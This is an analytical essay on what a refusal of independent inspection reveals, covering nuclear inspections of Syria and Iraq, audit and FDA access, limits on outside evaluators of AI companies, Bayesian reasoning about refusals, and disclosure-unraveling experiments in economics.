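# What a refusal of independent inspection does and does not show

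## What counts as refusing inspection, and what people conclude from it

Outsiders who suspect a government or a company of wrongdoing often ask to inspect it, and the suspect often keeps them out. This happens to nuclear inspectors, financial auditors, drug regulators, human rights investigators and now researchers who test AI models for safety. Two famous cases had opposite outcomes. Syria under Bashar al-Assad kept the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, away from sites linked to a building that Israel bombed in 2007. The agency judged in 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor, and in 2026, after a new government had opened the sites, IAEA inspectors saw the reactor's buried remains and 73 tonnes of uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026). Iraq under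 Saddam Hussein also obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, but *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, dated the effective end of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction capability to 1991.

Iraq may be an example of both outcomes. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008), points out that Saddam had such weapons in the early 1990s, lacked them in the late 1990s, and appears to have kept the world guessing both times. Inferring guilt from a refusal therefore requires care, including care with wording, because people say "refused inspection" of half a dozen different situations and draw at least three different conclusions from it.

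### Inspection and refusal

An independent inspection is an examination by someone the inspected party does not control, with enough access to find the alleged wrongdoing if it is there. A tour on which the host picks the rooms does not qualify because the access is too limited, and neither does an audit by a subsidiary the host controls.

For years the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies, could not fully inspect audit firms in China. PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for accepting that this had changed: its staff alone choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine; they see complete audit papers and keep what they need; and they can question everyone who worked on the audit. It then sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks and had them pick from the kinds of audit that the Chinese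 authorities had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. This was sensible, because the authorities would have conceded very little by opening only audits that were never in dispute.

How much access is enough depends on the allegation, so the allegation must be specified first. Digging at the Syrian site could show whether a reactor had stood there, but not whether Assad wanted a bomb. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the reactor's design very efficient for making weapons material but added that "intentions cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggested that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, according to Arab News' *Syria no longer under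 UN nuclear watchdog probe*.

A party refuses inspection when it is asked for access it could grant and decides not to grant some or all of it. North Korea gave a clear example in 1993, when the IAEA asked for a "special inspection" and North Korea turned it down. Special inspections are the IAEA's strongest power and let it enter sites a state has not declared (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009, *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*).

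A plant can refuse an inspection without saying so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug and device plants, gives examples in *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024). A plant can refuse by failing to unlock an area, or by not answering the phone while its staff are plainly at work inside. A manager who sends everyone home for the day and tells the investigator that the plant is not producing anything has also denied the inspection.

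### Partial refusals and things that only look like refusals

Most refusals are partial. Even Syria let inspectors into the bombed site once, in June 2008, as Dawn reported. Under a restriction of scope, inspectors get in, but some sites, records, people, models or time stay off limits. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that it would admit "embedded" evaluators from four outside organisations, who work inside the company for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen them. Much smaller restrictions can also matter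 a great deal. One of the FDA's examples is a company that deletes some of the columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over.

Vetting affects who the inspectors are. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. A host can have honest reasons to vet inspectors, such as security, and being able to reject some is far from controlling those it approves. But a host that can reject anyone likely to be difficult has some influence over the result before the work begins.

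Control over publication can undermine an inspection even when the inspectors saw everything they wanted. The AI evaluation group METR let the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) redact any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, has terms that make such gaps easier to see. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

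Delay is harder to classify, because it can ruin an inspection even if it ends in full access. Taipei Times (2010) reported that after the IAEA asked to check three Syrian military sites, landscaping changed how they looked. A later visit would not show inspectors the sites as they had been. Other delays improve an inspection. The FDA gives the example of a plant that manufactures only once a month and asks for another date so that the investigator can see the line running. The reason for a delay matters, and so does whether that reason still holds. In February 2012 Syria told the IAEA that it would answer the agency's questions later, given the security situation, which was indeed bad. More than eleven years later the agency was still waiting, and at some point in those years the postponement had become an unannounced refusal.

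In the remaining situations, inspectors don't get access, but the party has not refused because one of the ingredients of a refusal is missing. The party may be unable to grant access. For example, an FDA investigator who arrives unannounced during scheduled maintenance may find the plant closed, and the FDA accepts that as a potentially reasonable explanation. Inability still deserves some scrutiny, since a party can bring it about deliberately, as when a manager sends the staff home.

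Sometimes a third party forbids the access. PCAOB (2021) determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong "because of positions taken by PRC authorities". If anyone refused, it was the Chinese authorities, so any suspicion about the lack of access should fall on them before it falls on the audit firms. When the inspectors gained access a year later, they found numerous potential deficiencies, but the type and number were what they were used to finding on first inspections in other countries.

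A ban is also different from a request, because a company can decline a request. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another AI company, to suspend every foreign national's access to two of its models in June 2026. While that order stood, Anthropic could not lawfully have shown those models to a British tester. Some months later, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the UK's AI testing institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic appears to have complied, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Complying with such a request is still the company's decision, so it counts as a refusal with a reason attached, though it may be easy to defend because a government asked for it.

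Finally, perhaps nobody asked for the inspection. By February 2009 Syria had repeatedly turned down voluntary requests from the IAEA. But the agency had not invoked a special inspection, which would have made its request legally binding, and Acton and colleagues were urging it to do so. Syria had therefore refused access, but not the one kind of inspection that would have raised the legal question directly. Commentators often miss the difference between turning down a request and not sending an invitation. Al-Bab (2026), for instance, counts it against Syria that it invited no journalists to the bombed site, since this would have been an easy way to allay suspicion if the site was innocent. That may be true, but innocent people rarely invite journalists to confirm their innocence.

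### Three conclusions

The inference in Al-Bab runs from a closed door to the truth of the accusation. That is one conclusion a person can draw, and it is easy to confuse with two others:

- Belief: the refuser did what the accuser alleges.
- Breach: the refuser broke a duty to admit inspectors.
- Loss of assurance: outsiders cannot rely on the refuser's claim of good conduct. Assurance here means justified confidence in a claim, resting on evidence that outsiders could check.

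In a hypothetical case, people downstream of a factory say it dumps solvent into the river at night. The owner denies it and later turns away someone who has come to take samples.

Suppose first that the visitor is a volunteer from the village, whom the owner has no duty to admit. The factory has dumped nothing, and the owner refuses the visit to protect a secret process. Nobody else measures the water. The owner has broken no rule, and the only problem is that the villagers have just the owner's word that the factory is clean, which they would be right not to rely on.

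In another version of the case, the visitor is a government inspector, whom the owner must admit under the factory's permit. The owner sends her away because of an old quarrel between them. The factory is again clean, and this time the water authority runs its own meters on every outlet and publishes the readings. The owner has breached the permit and may deserve a fine. But there was no dumping, and the villagers can go on trusting the river because their confidence never depended on the visit.

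In the case of guilt alone, the visitor is again the volunteer, so there is no breach. The authority's meters cover every outlet on the plans and have shown clean water for years, but the owner dumps through an old pipe that is on nobody's plans. The accusation is therefore true, even though outsiders have good evidence that it is false. Outsiders could not knowingly hold both conclusions at once, but both can be true because good evidence sometimes misleads.

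Which of these conclusions can be drawn depends partly on why inspectors lacked access. The easiest to support is a loss of assurance, which can occur even when the party to be inspected is not at fault. American investors in Chinese companies lacked the protection of inspected audits in 2021 whether the blame lay with the auditors or with Beijing. How much assurance is lost depends on how much was off limits and on what other evidence there is. A breach requires a duty and normally a request made under it, so voluntary access or the lack of a request usually rules it out. Treating the refusal as evidence of guilt requires some reason to think that a guilty party would have been more likely to refuse than an innocent one.

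*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024) describes, in its background, how the IAEA kept similar questions apart in 2011. Its director general judged it very likely that the bombed building was a reactor, based on a technical evaluation of all the agency's information. He offered no assessment of three other sites allegedly linked to the building, because the agency was unable to make one. The IAEA's board then found Syria in non-compliance because it had breached its duty to declare, by building an undeclared reactor and failing to supply the design information. The board called for access to sites and people as a remedy.

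### When the facts stay uncertain

A refusal often leaves a question permanently unanswered, but somebody may still have to make a decision. The law deals with this partly through the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if the facts remain uncertain. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears that burden, so a court left in real doubt must acquit.

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that a court must take as true until the other side disproves it. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead, but the presumption ends if the person is found alive.

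These rules can decide the outcome in the factory case. If the villagers must prove the dumping, the owner can win by keeping the gate shut. But if the owner must prove that the factory is clean to renew its permit, refusing inspection means losing the permit. A legislature could also require courts to presume dumping whenever an owner turns an inspector away, unless the owner disproves it. These rules don't change what is in the river or how strongly the evidence supports either side, so a person can accept that the owner should lose the permit and still think that the factory is probably clean.

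Problems arise when people start to treat a rule for deciding as a belief about the facts. The presidential commission on the American intelligence failure over Iraq described this in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005). Because Saddam had used chemical weapons and concealed programmes in the past, analysts supposed that he probably still had hidden stocks. The commission thought this hypothesis reasonable. Over time, though, it "hardened into a presumption", and analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Almost nothing could rebut that presumption. For example, Iraq said that the high-strength aluminium tubes it had bought were for rockets. The tubes matched, in size and material, those of rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the explanation as a cover story.

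## How far a refusal should change belief in the allegation

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, needs two inputs here. One is how probable the allegation was before the refusal. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the refusal is if the allegation is true, divided by how probable it is if the allegation is false. In odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

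*odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio*

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio above 1 makes the refusal evidence of guilt, a ratio below 1 makes it evidence of innocence, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves belief unchanged.

### The rate of innocent refusal

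Suppose the villagers have a 20% chance of being right about the factory, and owners who dump solvent refuse inspection 90% of the time. How much a refusal should raise that 20% depends on how often innocent owners refuse.

| Innocent owners who refuse | Likelihood ratio | Probability of dumping after a refusal | Probability of dumping after consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% | 3.4% |
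| 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |

If 90% of guilty owners and 30% of innocent owners would refuse inspection, a refusal triples the odds of guilt. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%, so the owner is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

Pointing out that a polluter would obviously keep inspectors out adds little. Even if every guilty owner refused, the 43% probability of dumping would rise only to 45%. The result depends mostly on the share of innocent owners who would refuse, which is also the figure people are least likely to know. They can still calculate how low it would have to be for dumping to be more likely than not, which in this example is below 22.5%.

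The allegation's starting probability matters too. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 1% to 3%, and a probability of 60% to 82%. A refusal of ordinary evidential strength therefore leaves a far-fetched allegation unlikely.

Psychology is one of the few fields where researchers have counted innocent refusals. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, examined 49 papers whose authors had been asked for their raw data. Seven papers had a serious error, meaning that a result reported as statistically significant was not significant when recalculated. Nobody shared the data for those seven papers, or for 21 of the other 42. The likelihood ratio was therefore only 2, and a failure to share raised the chance of a serious error from 14% to 25%.

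That modest effect nearly disappeared in a larger sample. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, applied the same test to 286 papers. Authors withheld data for 14 of the 21 papers with a serious error (67%) and for 164 of the 265 without one (62%), a ratio of about 1.08. Learning that a paper's data were withheld therefore raises the chance that it has a serious error from 7.3% to 7.9%.

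The researchers asked for data in the earlier study had all signed a statement that they would share it for checks of this kind. Those who didn't share were in breach, but judging by the larger sample, the breach was almost no evidence of error. Few openly refused. Wicherts and colleagues report that of the 28 who sent nothing, 13 never replied and 12 promised data that still hadn't come six years later. The other three said they had lost the data or lacked the time to prepare it.

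These figures are a limited guide to accused parties, because both studies could count only errors visible in the published text, some of which may be typos, and the requests did not accuse anyone. Refusal separated the guilty from the innocent better in an experiment by Kassin and Norwick (2004), *Why People Waive Their Miranda Rights*. A "detective" asked 72 participants, some guilty of a mock theft and some innocent, to give up their rights to silence and a lawyer. The innocent were significantly more likely to agree.

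A ratio from one setting may be badly wrong in another. For governments accused of hiding weapons, there are few cases and the truth often stays unknown, so how often innocent governments refuse is a matter of judgement. Trying several values, as in the table, is better than relying on a single guess.

### Consent has to count too

If a refusal raises the probability of guilt, consent must lower it. Suppose again that 30% of innocent owners refuse, so 70% consent, while only 10% of guilty owners do. Consent then lowers the probability of dumping from 20% to about 3%.

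Before the villagers ask, they can work out that the owner has a 42% chance of refusing and a 58% chance of consenting. A refusal would put the probability of the allegation at 43%, and consent would put it at 3.4%. The weighted average is 0.42 × 43% + 0.58 × 3.4%, or 20%, the same as their starting probability. The two must match, because if the average were higher, the villagers could justify more suspicion simply by planning to ask.

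The balance applies to the size of the changes as well as their direction. If 80% of innocent owners refuse, a refusal is expected and raises belief in the allegation by only 2 percentage points, while consent is surprising and lowers it by 9.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on this rule from Read the Sequences, uses the work of Friedrich Spee to illustrate how people break it. Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how accusers reasoned about a woman in prison. They took fear as proof of her guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front. Anyone who followed a single case would have heard only half of this reasoning and might have found it plausible.

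An accuser makes the same mistake by treating a refusal as proof that the factory has something to hide and consent as proof that the owner has already cleaned up. The worry is reasonable, since some guilty owners do consent because they expect to fool the inspectors. But the more guilty owners consent, the less a refusal can show. If half of guilty owners consent and 30% of innocent owners refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 20% to only 29%, and consent lowers it to only 15%.

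The White House came close to Spee's pattern in December 2002, just after UN inspectors returned to Iraq. A reporter noted that the inspectors had visited sites President Bush and Prime Minister Blair had called suspicious, and had apparently found nothing. Press secretary Ari Fleischer answered that this "underscores the President's concern about Iraq moving things around", according to Scoop's *White House Briefing* (2002).

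Finding weapons at those sites would certainly have made the White House more confident that Iraq had them, so finding none should have made it less confident, if only slightly. Empty sites could make it more likely that Iraq was moving its weapons around, relative to the possibility that it kept them at those sites, but the total probability that Iraq had weapons still had to fall.

In Fleischer's defence, a few days of visits by a small team were weak evidence, and he said it was too soon to judge. He also had a reason for suspicion that didn't depend on the visits. Iraq had denied having such weapons in the 1990s and inspectors then found them, as he recalled two days later in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002). That record could justify a high starting probability, but it didn't make finding nothing in a building further evidence of weapons.

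### Hiding something else

So far, "innocent" has covered everyone who has not done what the accuser alleges, including people with other things to hide. The factory owner, for example, might be protecting a secret process or underpaying the night shift. To see how such secrets affect the inference, suppose there are three possibilities. The first row includes all owners guilty of the alleged offence, whether or not they have other secrets.

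| What is behind the gate | Before the refusal | Chance of refusing | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alleged offence | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| Only another secret | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| Nothing to hide | 50% | 10% | 13% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of refusing gives 9%, 24% and 5%. These add up to 38%, the overall chance of a refusal, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

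The villagers can now be 87% sure that the owner is hiding something, up from 50%, but they should still think it unlikely that the owner is dumping solvent. A refusal is good evidence that someone has something to hide but poor evidence of what it is, because people hiding the alleged offence and people hiding something else both tend to refuse. In this example, an owner who is dumping solvent is only 1.5 times as likely to refuse as an owner with another secret.

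A narrower request can help separate owners who dump from those with another secret. The villagers could offer managed access, an inspection designed to answer the question at issue while shielding unrelated secrets. For example, they might ask to sample the outflow pipes without entering the building. Suppose that, among owners who refused the full inspection, 85% of those who dump would also refuse this offer, compared with 15% of those with another secret and 5% of those with nothing to hide. A second refusal would then raise the probability of dumping from 24% to about 67%. It is more informative because the narrower request removes the other secret as a reason to refuse, but only if the owner believes that secret will stay protected.

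### Policies, exceptions and repeated refusals

The likelihood ratio should take into account the whole history of a refusal. It compares how often guilty and innocent parties would behave in this particular way in these circumstances. If people know that the owner refuses everybody, for example, the ratio should reflect that as well as the refusal itself.

A refusal can be no evidence of guilt if the owner has a blanket policy of refusing inspections. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of someone looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Normally, a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend at the cabin always covers up any tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not there was a bear, so its smoothness is not evidence either way. Likewise, if an owner would turn everyone away, guilty or not, the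 refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The choice of policy may still be evidence. If 40% of owners who dump adopt a rule against visitors and 20% of other owners do, learning of the rule raises the probability of dumping from 20% to 33%. The villagers should make that change only once, when they learn of the rule, not each time the owner applies it. They should also check that the rule exists, since an owner who gives tours to customers and school groups does not refuse everyone. A rule older than the alleged dumping can hardly have been a response to it.

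Fleischer in effect gave an explanation of this kind in December 2002, when North Korea rejected an IAEA call to open its facilities. According to the White House transcript, he called the rejection another example of the country's "isolationism". If a country keeps nearly everyone out, one more refusal is weak evidence of what is inside. There was also little left to infer, because North Korea had already admitted to a nuclear programme, as a reporter at the briefing pointed out.

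Refusing one site after opening others can be much more suspicious than refusing them all, but it isn't always. Suppose a company has ten plants, and there is a 20% chance that one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, is dumping solvent. The company opens nine, thorough inspections find nothing, and it refuses to open the tenth. If 90% of guilty companies would close only the dumping plant, and 30% of innocent companies would close one plant, equally likely to be any of the ten, the probability of dumping is now 43%. That is the same as when the factory owner refused outright. The nine clean inspections don't help the company because a guilty company would have opened nine clean plants too.

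The answer changes if the company has a known reason to close the tenth plant in particular. Suppose that plant houses its secret process, and that the 30% of innocent companies that keep a plant closed would all choose that one. The probability of dumping then falls to about 7%, well below the original 20%, because the inspections have ruled out nine of the ten places where the dumping could have been, and a refusal at the tenth is not very surprising even if the company is innocent.

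Syria refused to let the IAEA inspect three military sites. Armies keep outsiders off their bases for many reasons, so this refusal was weaker evidence than a refusal to open ordinary warehouses would have been. The landscaping that followed the IAEA's request is separate evidence, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often armies landscape their bases for unrelated reasons.

Suppose next that an owner has let inspectors in every year, but stops a week after a villager describes a hidden pipe. A long-standing policy against inspections can't explain this refusal. If 60% of guilty owners would refuse inspectors after such an allegation, and only 5% of innocent owners withdraw access in an ordinary year, the likelihood ratio seems to be 12, which would raise the probability of guilt from 20% to 75%.

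But this owner has just been publicly accused, so the right comparison is with innocent owners in the same position, who may be angry or have hired a cautious lawyer. If 20% of them would withdraw access, the ratio is 3 and the probability is back to 43%. It should be higher if the owner still admits inspectors everywhere except the stretch of bank where the villager saw the pipe, because an innocent owner who was angry would be more likely to close the whole site.

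Repeated refusals are easy to overcount. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each refusal is a fresh decision, so that an innocent owner who refused yesterday is no more likely than any other innocent owner to refuse today. In that case, five refusals with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243, which raises a 20% suspicion to 98%.

Often all five refusals come from a single policy. Suppose that 20% of innocent owners refuse every request on principle, while the rest refuse one request in eight for passing reasons, such as a broken boiler. Together they refuse 30% of first requests, as before. Suppose also that 90% of guilty owners refuse every time. The first refusal raises the probability of dumping to 43% and the second to 51%, but further refusals can never raise it above 53%. The villagers can soon rule out passing reasons by repeating the request, but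 they need a different request or a different kind of evidence to tell a guilty owner from one who refuses on principle.

### When nobody has looked

A refusal is something the factory did, and it can be evidence. The lack of an inspection report should not be used as further evidence, though people on both sides are tempted to use it that way. The factory's defenders say that nobody has found any dumping, and its accusers say that nobody has shown the river to be clean.

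Both are arguments from ignorance. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes two versions: inferring that a claim is true because there is no evidence against it, and inferring that it is false because there is no evidence for it. Tuzet calls this a fallacy but allows that a lack of evidence sometimes proves something. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, explores when such reasoning is respectable. Stephens explains the premise Walton's answer depends on, which is that I would have evidence of the claim if it were true. That premise holds for a bear that would have left tracks in fresh snow, but not for a factory that nobody has entered.

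The premise can also be partly true. If an inspection would detect dumping 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of dumping from 20% to 2.4%. If the inspectors see so little that they would detect it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 17%. With no inspection, the chance of detection is zero and the lack of findings changes nothing, so any change in the villagers' belief has to come from the refusal itself.

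In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer objects to tying the value of absent evidence closely to how strongly people expected to find it. Researchers who study the distant past use such absences even though they rarely expect to find much, and Brewer thinks they are right to, because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. People can sensibly use a clean result from a narrow inspection in the same way, and it should at least prompt them to ask what the inspectors could have seen. This gives them a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't make the clean result any stronger as evidence.

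Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said of Iraq's weapons in June 2002 that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". Stephens argues that this was wrong, because the UN inspectors had searched and a failed search is evidence of absence. He is right about failed searches, but when Rumsfeld spoke, UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than three years, so the lack of new findings on the ground meant very little. The slogan became misleading that November, when the inspectors returned and began searching.

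Once inspectors were back in Iraq, the White House made the opposite argument. Fox News summarised its position as Saddam being guilty until he proved himself innocent, and Fleischer stressed that although inspectors had found no smoking gun, the absence of weapons was "not assured". He was right, but to conclude that Iraq had weapons, he needed evidence that was more likely if they existed than if they did not. Early in an inspection, anyone would expect to lack proof that the weapons were gone, whether or not they existed.

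## The argument that an innocent party would open its doors

Nobody has a good count of how often innocent governments refuse inspection, but economists have an argument that innocent parties should almost never refuse. An innocent party gains by proving its innocence, so it will let inspectors in if doing so would prove it. Al-Bab's complaint that Syria could easily have invited journalists is an informal version of this argument.

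Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, formalised this argument for sellers. They advised buyers to assume that anything a seller leaves out about his product is unfavourable. Economists call the process behind this advice unraveling. Sellers with progressively worse products disclose what they know so that buyers don't take them for the worst, until only those with the worst products stay silent.

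### How a refusal comes to mean the worst

Suppose the factories along a river range from level 1, the dirtiest, to level 5, the cleanest, and all five levels are equally common. Every owner wants the villagers to think their factory is as clean as possible. An owner can admit an inspector, who will find the true level and publish it, or refuse.

If the villagers infer nothing from a shut gate, they will assume that the factory behind it is average, which is level 3. Owners at levels 4 and 5 can then improve their reputations by opening. The remaining shut factories are at levels 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the owner at level 3 does better by opening too. That leaves levels 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the owner at level 2 opens as well. Only the level 1 factory stays shut, and the villagers know how dirty it is without going in.

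The steps need not happen one after another, because owners and villagers who can all reason this way will go straight to the final outcome. With only two levels, guilty and innocent, one step is enough. Every innocent owner opens their doors, so a refusal proves guilt.

The argument works only if an inspection can verify the facts and puts little burden on the owner. Everyone must also know that the owner has the facts to show, and the villagers must be sceptical of a shut gate. The argument also assumes that the owner wants to look innocent to everyone who is watching. A government with enemies may not want that, and the model by Baliga and Sjöström covers one that prefers to keep its enemies uncertain about its weapons.

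### When a premise fails

If nobody could verify the facts, every owner would claim to be at level 5 and the villagers would learn nothing. Partial verification is more common. On a guided tour, for example, everything the visitors see is real, but the host has chosen it.

The unraveling stops partway when inspection is costly to the owner. Suppose that admitting the inspector disrupts production, and that this hurts each owner as much as losing 0.8 of a level in the villagers' eyes. An owner at level 4 gets 3.2 by opening, which is still better than the 3 it would get by staying shut. After levels 4 and 5 have opened, level 3 gets 2.2 by opening and 2 by staying shut, so it opens as well. But level 2 would get 1.2 by opening and 1.5 by staying shut. Levels 1 and 2 therefore both stay shut, and the villagers can't tell them apart. Verrecchia (1983) showed more generally that when disclosure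 is costly, all types below some threshold stay silent, a result that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises.

The same factories with the same costs could also behave differently. If the villagers assume from the start that every shut factory is at level 1, the owner at level 2 would get 1.2 by opening and 1 by staying shut, so he opens after all, and the villagers' assumption proves correct. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost rules out full unraveling only if some parties would be worse off paying it than letting everyone think the worst of them. In this example, the cost would have to be more than 1. Below that, who refuses depends partly on how people usually interpret refusals.

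Harsh assumptions aren't self-confirming in this way when some parties have nothing they could show. Suppose that inspection is free again, but a quarter of owners, spread evenly across the five levels, share an outflow pipe with a neighbour, so no inspector could tell whose waste is whose. The villagers don't know which owners these are. Owners at levels 3, 4 and 5 still open their doors if they can prove their level. The factories without a published result are those at levels 1 and 2, plus those at higher levels with shared pipes. Their average level is about 2.2, so an owner at level 2 who could prove it is better off refusing inspection. More than a quarter of these factories are at level 3 or higher and lack a published result only because they have nothing to show, so a villager who assumed they were all at level 1 would be badly wrong.

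This exception comes from Dye (1985). *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a later paper on the same problem, uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general. People who question a witness like Gonzales are often unsure both what happened and how much he knows, and the paper describes his motives as still murky some ten years later. A party can also choose to have nothing to show. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) pointed out that sellers may decide not to test their products so that nobody can later demand the results. An owner who expects awkward questions has the same reason not to install a meter on the pipe.

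### Experiments on silence

Economists can use a laboratory experiment to test whether people are sceptical enough of silence, while making sure that the other premises hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) did this at Harvard with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. They revised the paper in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2021.

The participants played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Reporting was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number. In theory, senders should therefore report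 any number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent.

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth repeated the experiment in Nottingham with 30 rounds and two receivers for each sender. The table gives the results for their basic version and for two of the Harvard groups. Players in the Harvard feedback group learned the true number after every round, while the other two groups never learned the number when the sender stayed silent.

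| | Harvard, no feedback | Harvard, feedback | Nottingham, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who reported it | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Senders with a 2 who reported it | 42% | 50% | 27% |
| Senders with a 3 who reported it | 82% | 85% | 63% |
| Senders with a 4 who reported it | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| Senders with a 5 who reported it | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Average number held by silent senders | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
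| Average guess about silent senders | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.26 |

Unraveling went most of the way but stopped at 2. Receivers treated silence as bad news, guessing well below 3, the average of all the numbers, but their guesses were still too high. In the Harvard group without feedback, a silent sender could expect a guess of 2.24, so anyone with a 1 or a 2 was right to say nothing.

Not all senders benefited from silence. Those with a 3 lost by staying silent, yet more than a third of them in Nottingham did so. Montero and Sheth therefore partly attribute the failure of unraveling to senders with middle numbers, who would have gained by reporting more often.

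Receivers seem to have gone wrong by overestimating how often senders with respectable numbers stayed silent. When Jin and colleagues asked receivers afterwards what percentage of senders with a 2 had reported it, the average answer in the Harvard group without feedback was 27%, while the true figure was 42%. Receivers also underestimated the reporting rate for senders with a 3. The equivalent mistake with inspections is to overestimate how often innocent parties refuse them.

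But receivers who had followed the theory would have done no better on average. In the same group, senders with a 1 were about four times as likely to stay silent as the rest, but they made up only half of the silent senders, and 16% had a 3 or higher. A receiver who guessed 1 every time would have been too low by an average of 0.73, while the actual guesses were too high by an average of 0.51. In Nottingham, always guessing 1 would have been too low by 0.96, while the actual guesses were too high by only 0.30. Assuming that only the worst stay silent was a mistake even though the experimenters had removed the usual honest reasons for silence.

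Feedback eventually corrected receivers' guesses about silent senders. In the Harvard feedback group, the average guess fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. Without feedback, players who kept the same role throughout were about as far off at the end as at the beginning.

Other remedies didn't work. Receivers did no better when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten. Showing players how often senders had reported each number didn't help significantly either, although the economists had called this remedy effective in a VoxEU account of an early version of the study. Montero and Sheth let receivers discuss their guesses in a chat, and in another version they presented the numbers as restaurant hygiene ratings. Neither change made receivers significantly more sceptical.

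Unraveling has gone further in some other experiments. Jin and colleagues cite Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in which buyers bid at auction for items that sellers could leave undescribed. Both the prices and the quality of the undescribed items unraveled.

A newer experiment studied something closer to a guided tour than to a refused inspection. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders up to 50 pieces of genuine but imperfect evidence and let them show only one or three. The more evidence senders had to choose from, the more flattering the pieces they showed. Receivers became more sceptical as the choice widened, but not sceptical enough. They misjudged hand-picked evidence about as badly as missing evidence, but senders picked flattering evidence far more often than they withheld evidence altogether, so hand-picking distorted receivers'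 guesses more overall.

The finding is a reason to be wary of inspections with restricted scope. A company that opens three sites of its own choosing may mislead people more than one that opens none, and requiring it to open three won't help much if it can choose them from 50. But a minority of senders consistently withheld the flattering evidence they had when the truth was bad, apparently because they disliked deceiving people.

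### Films and job applications

People outside laboratories also seem to be less suspicious of silence than they should be. Film studios usually show films to critics before release but occasionally withhold one. If filmgoers reasoned as the theory predicts, they would expect a withheld film to be terrible, and the studio would gain nothing by withholding it. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office.

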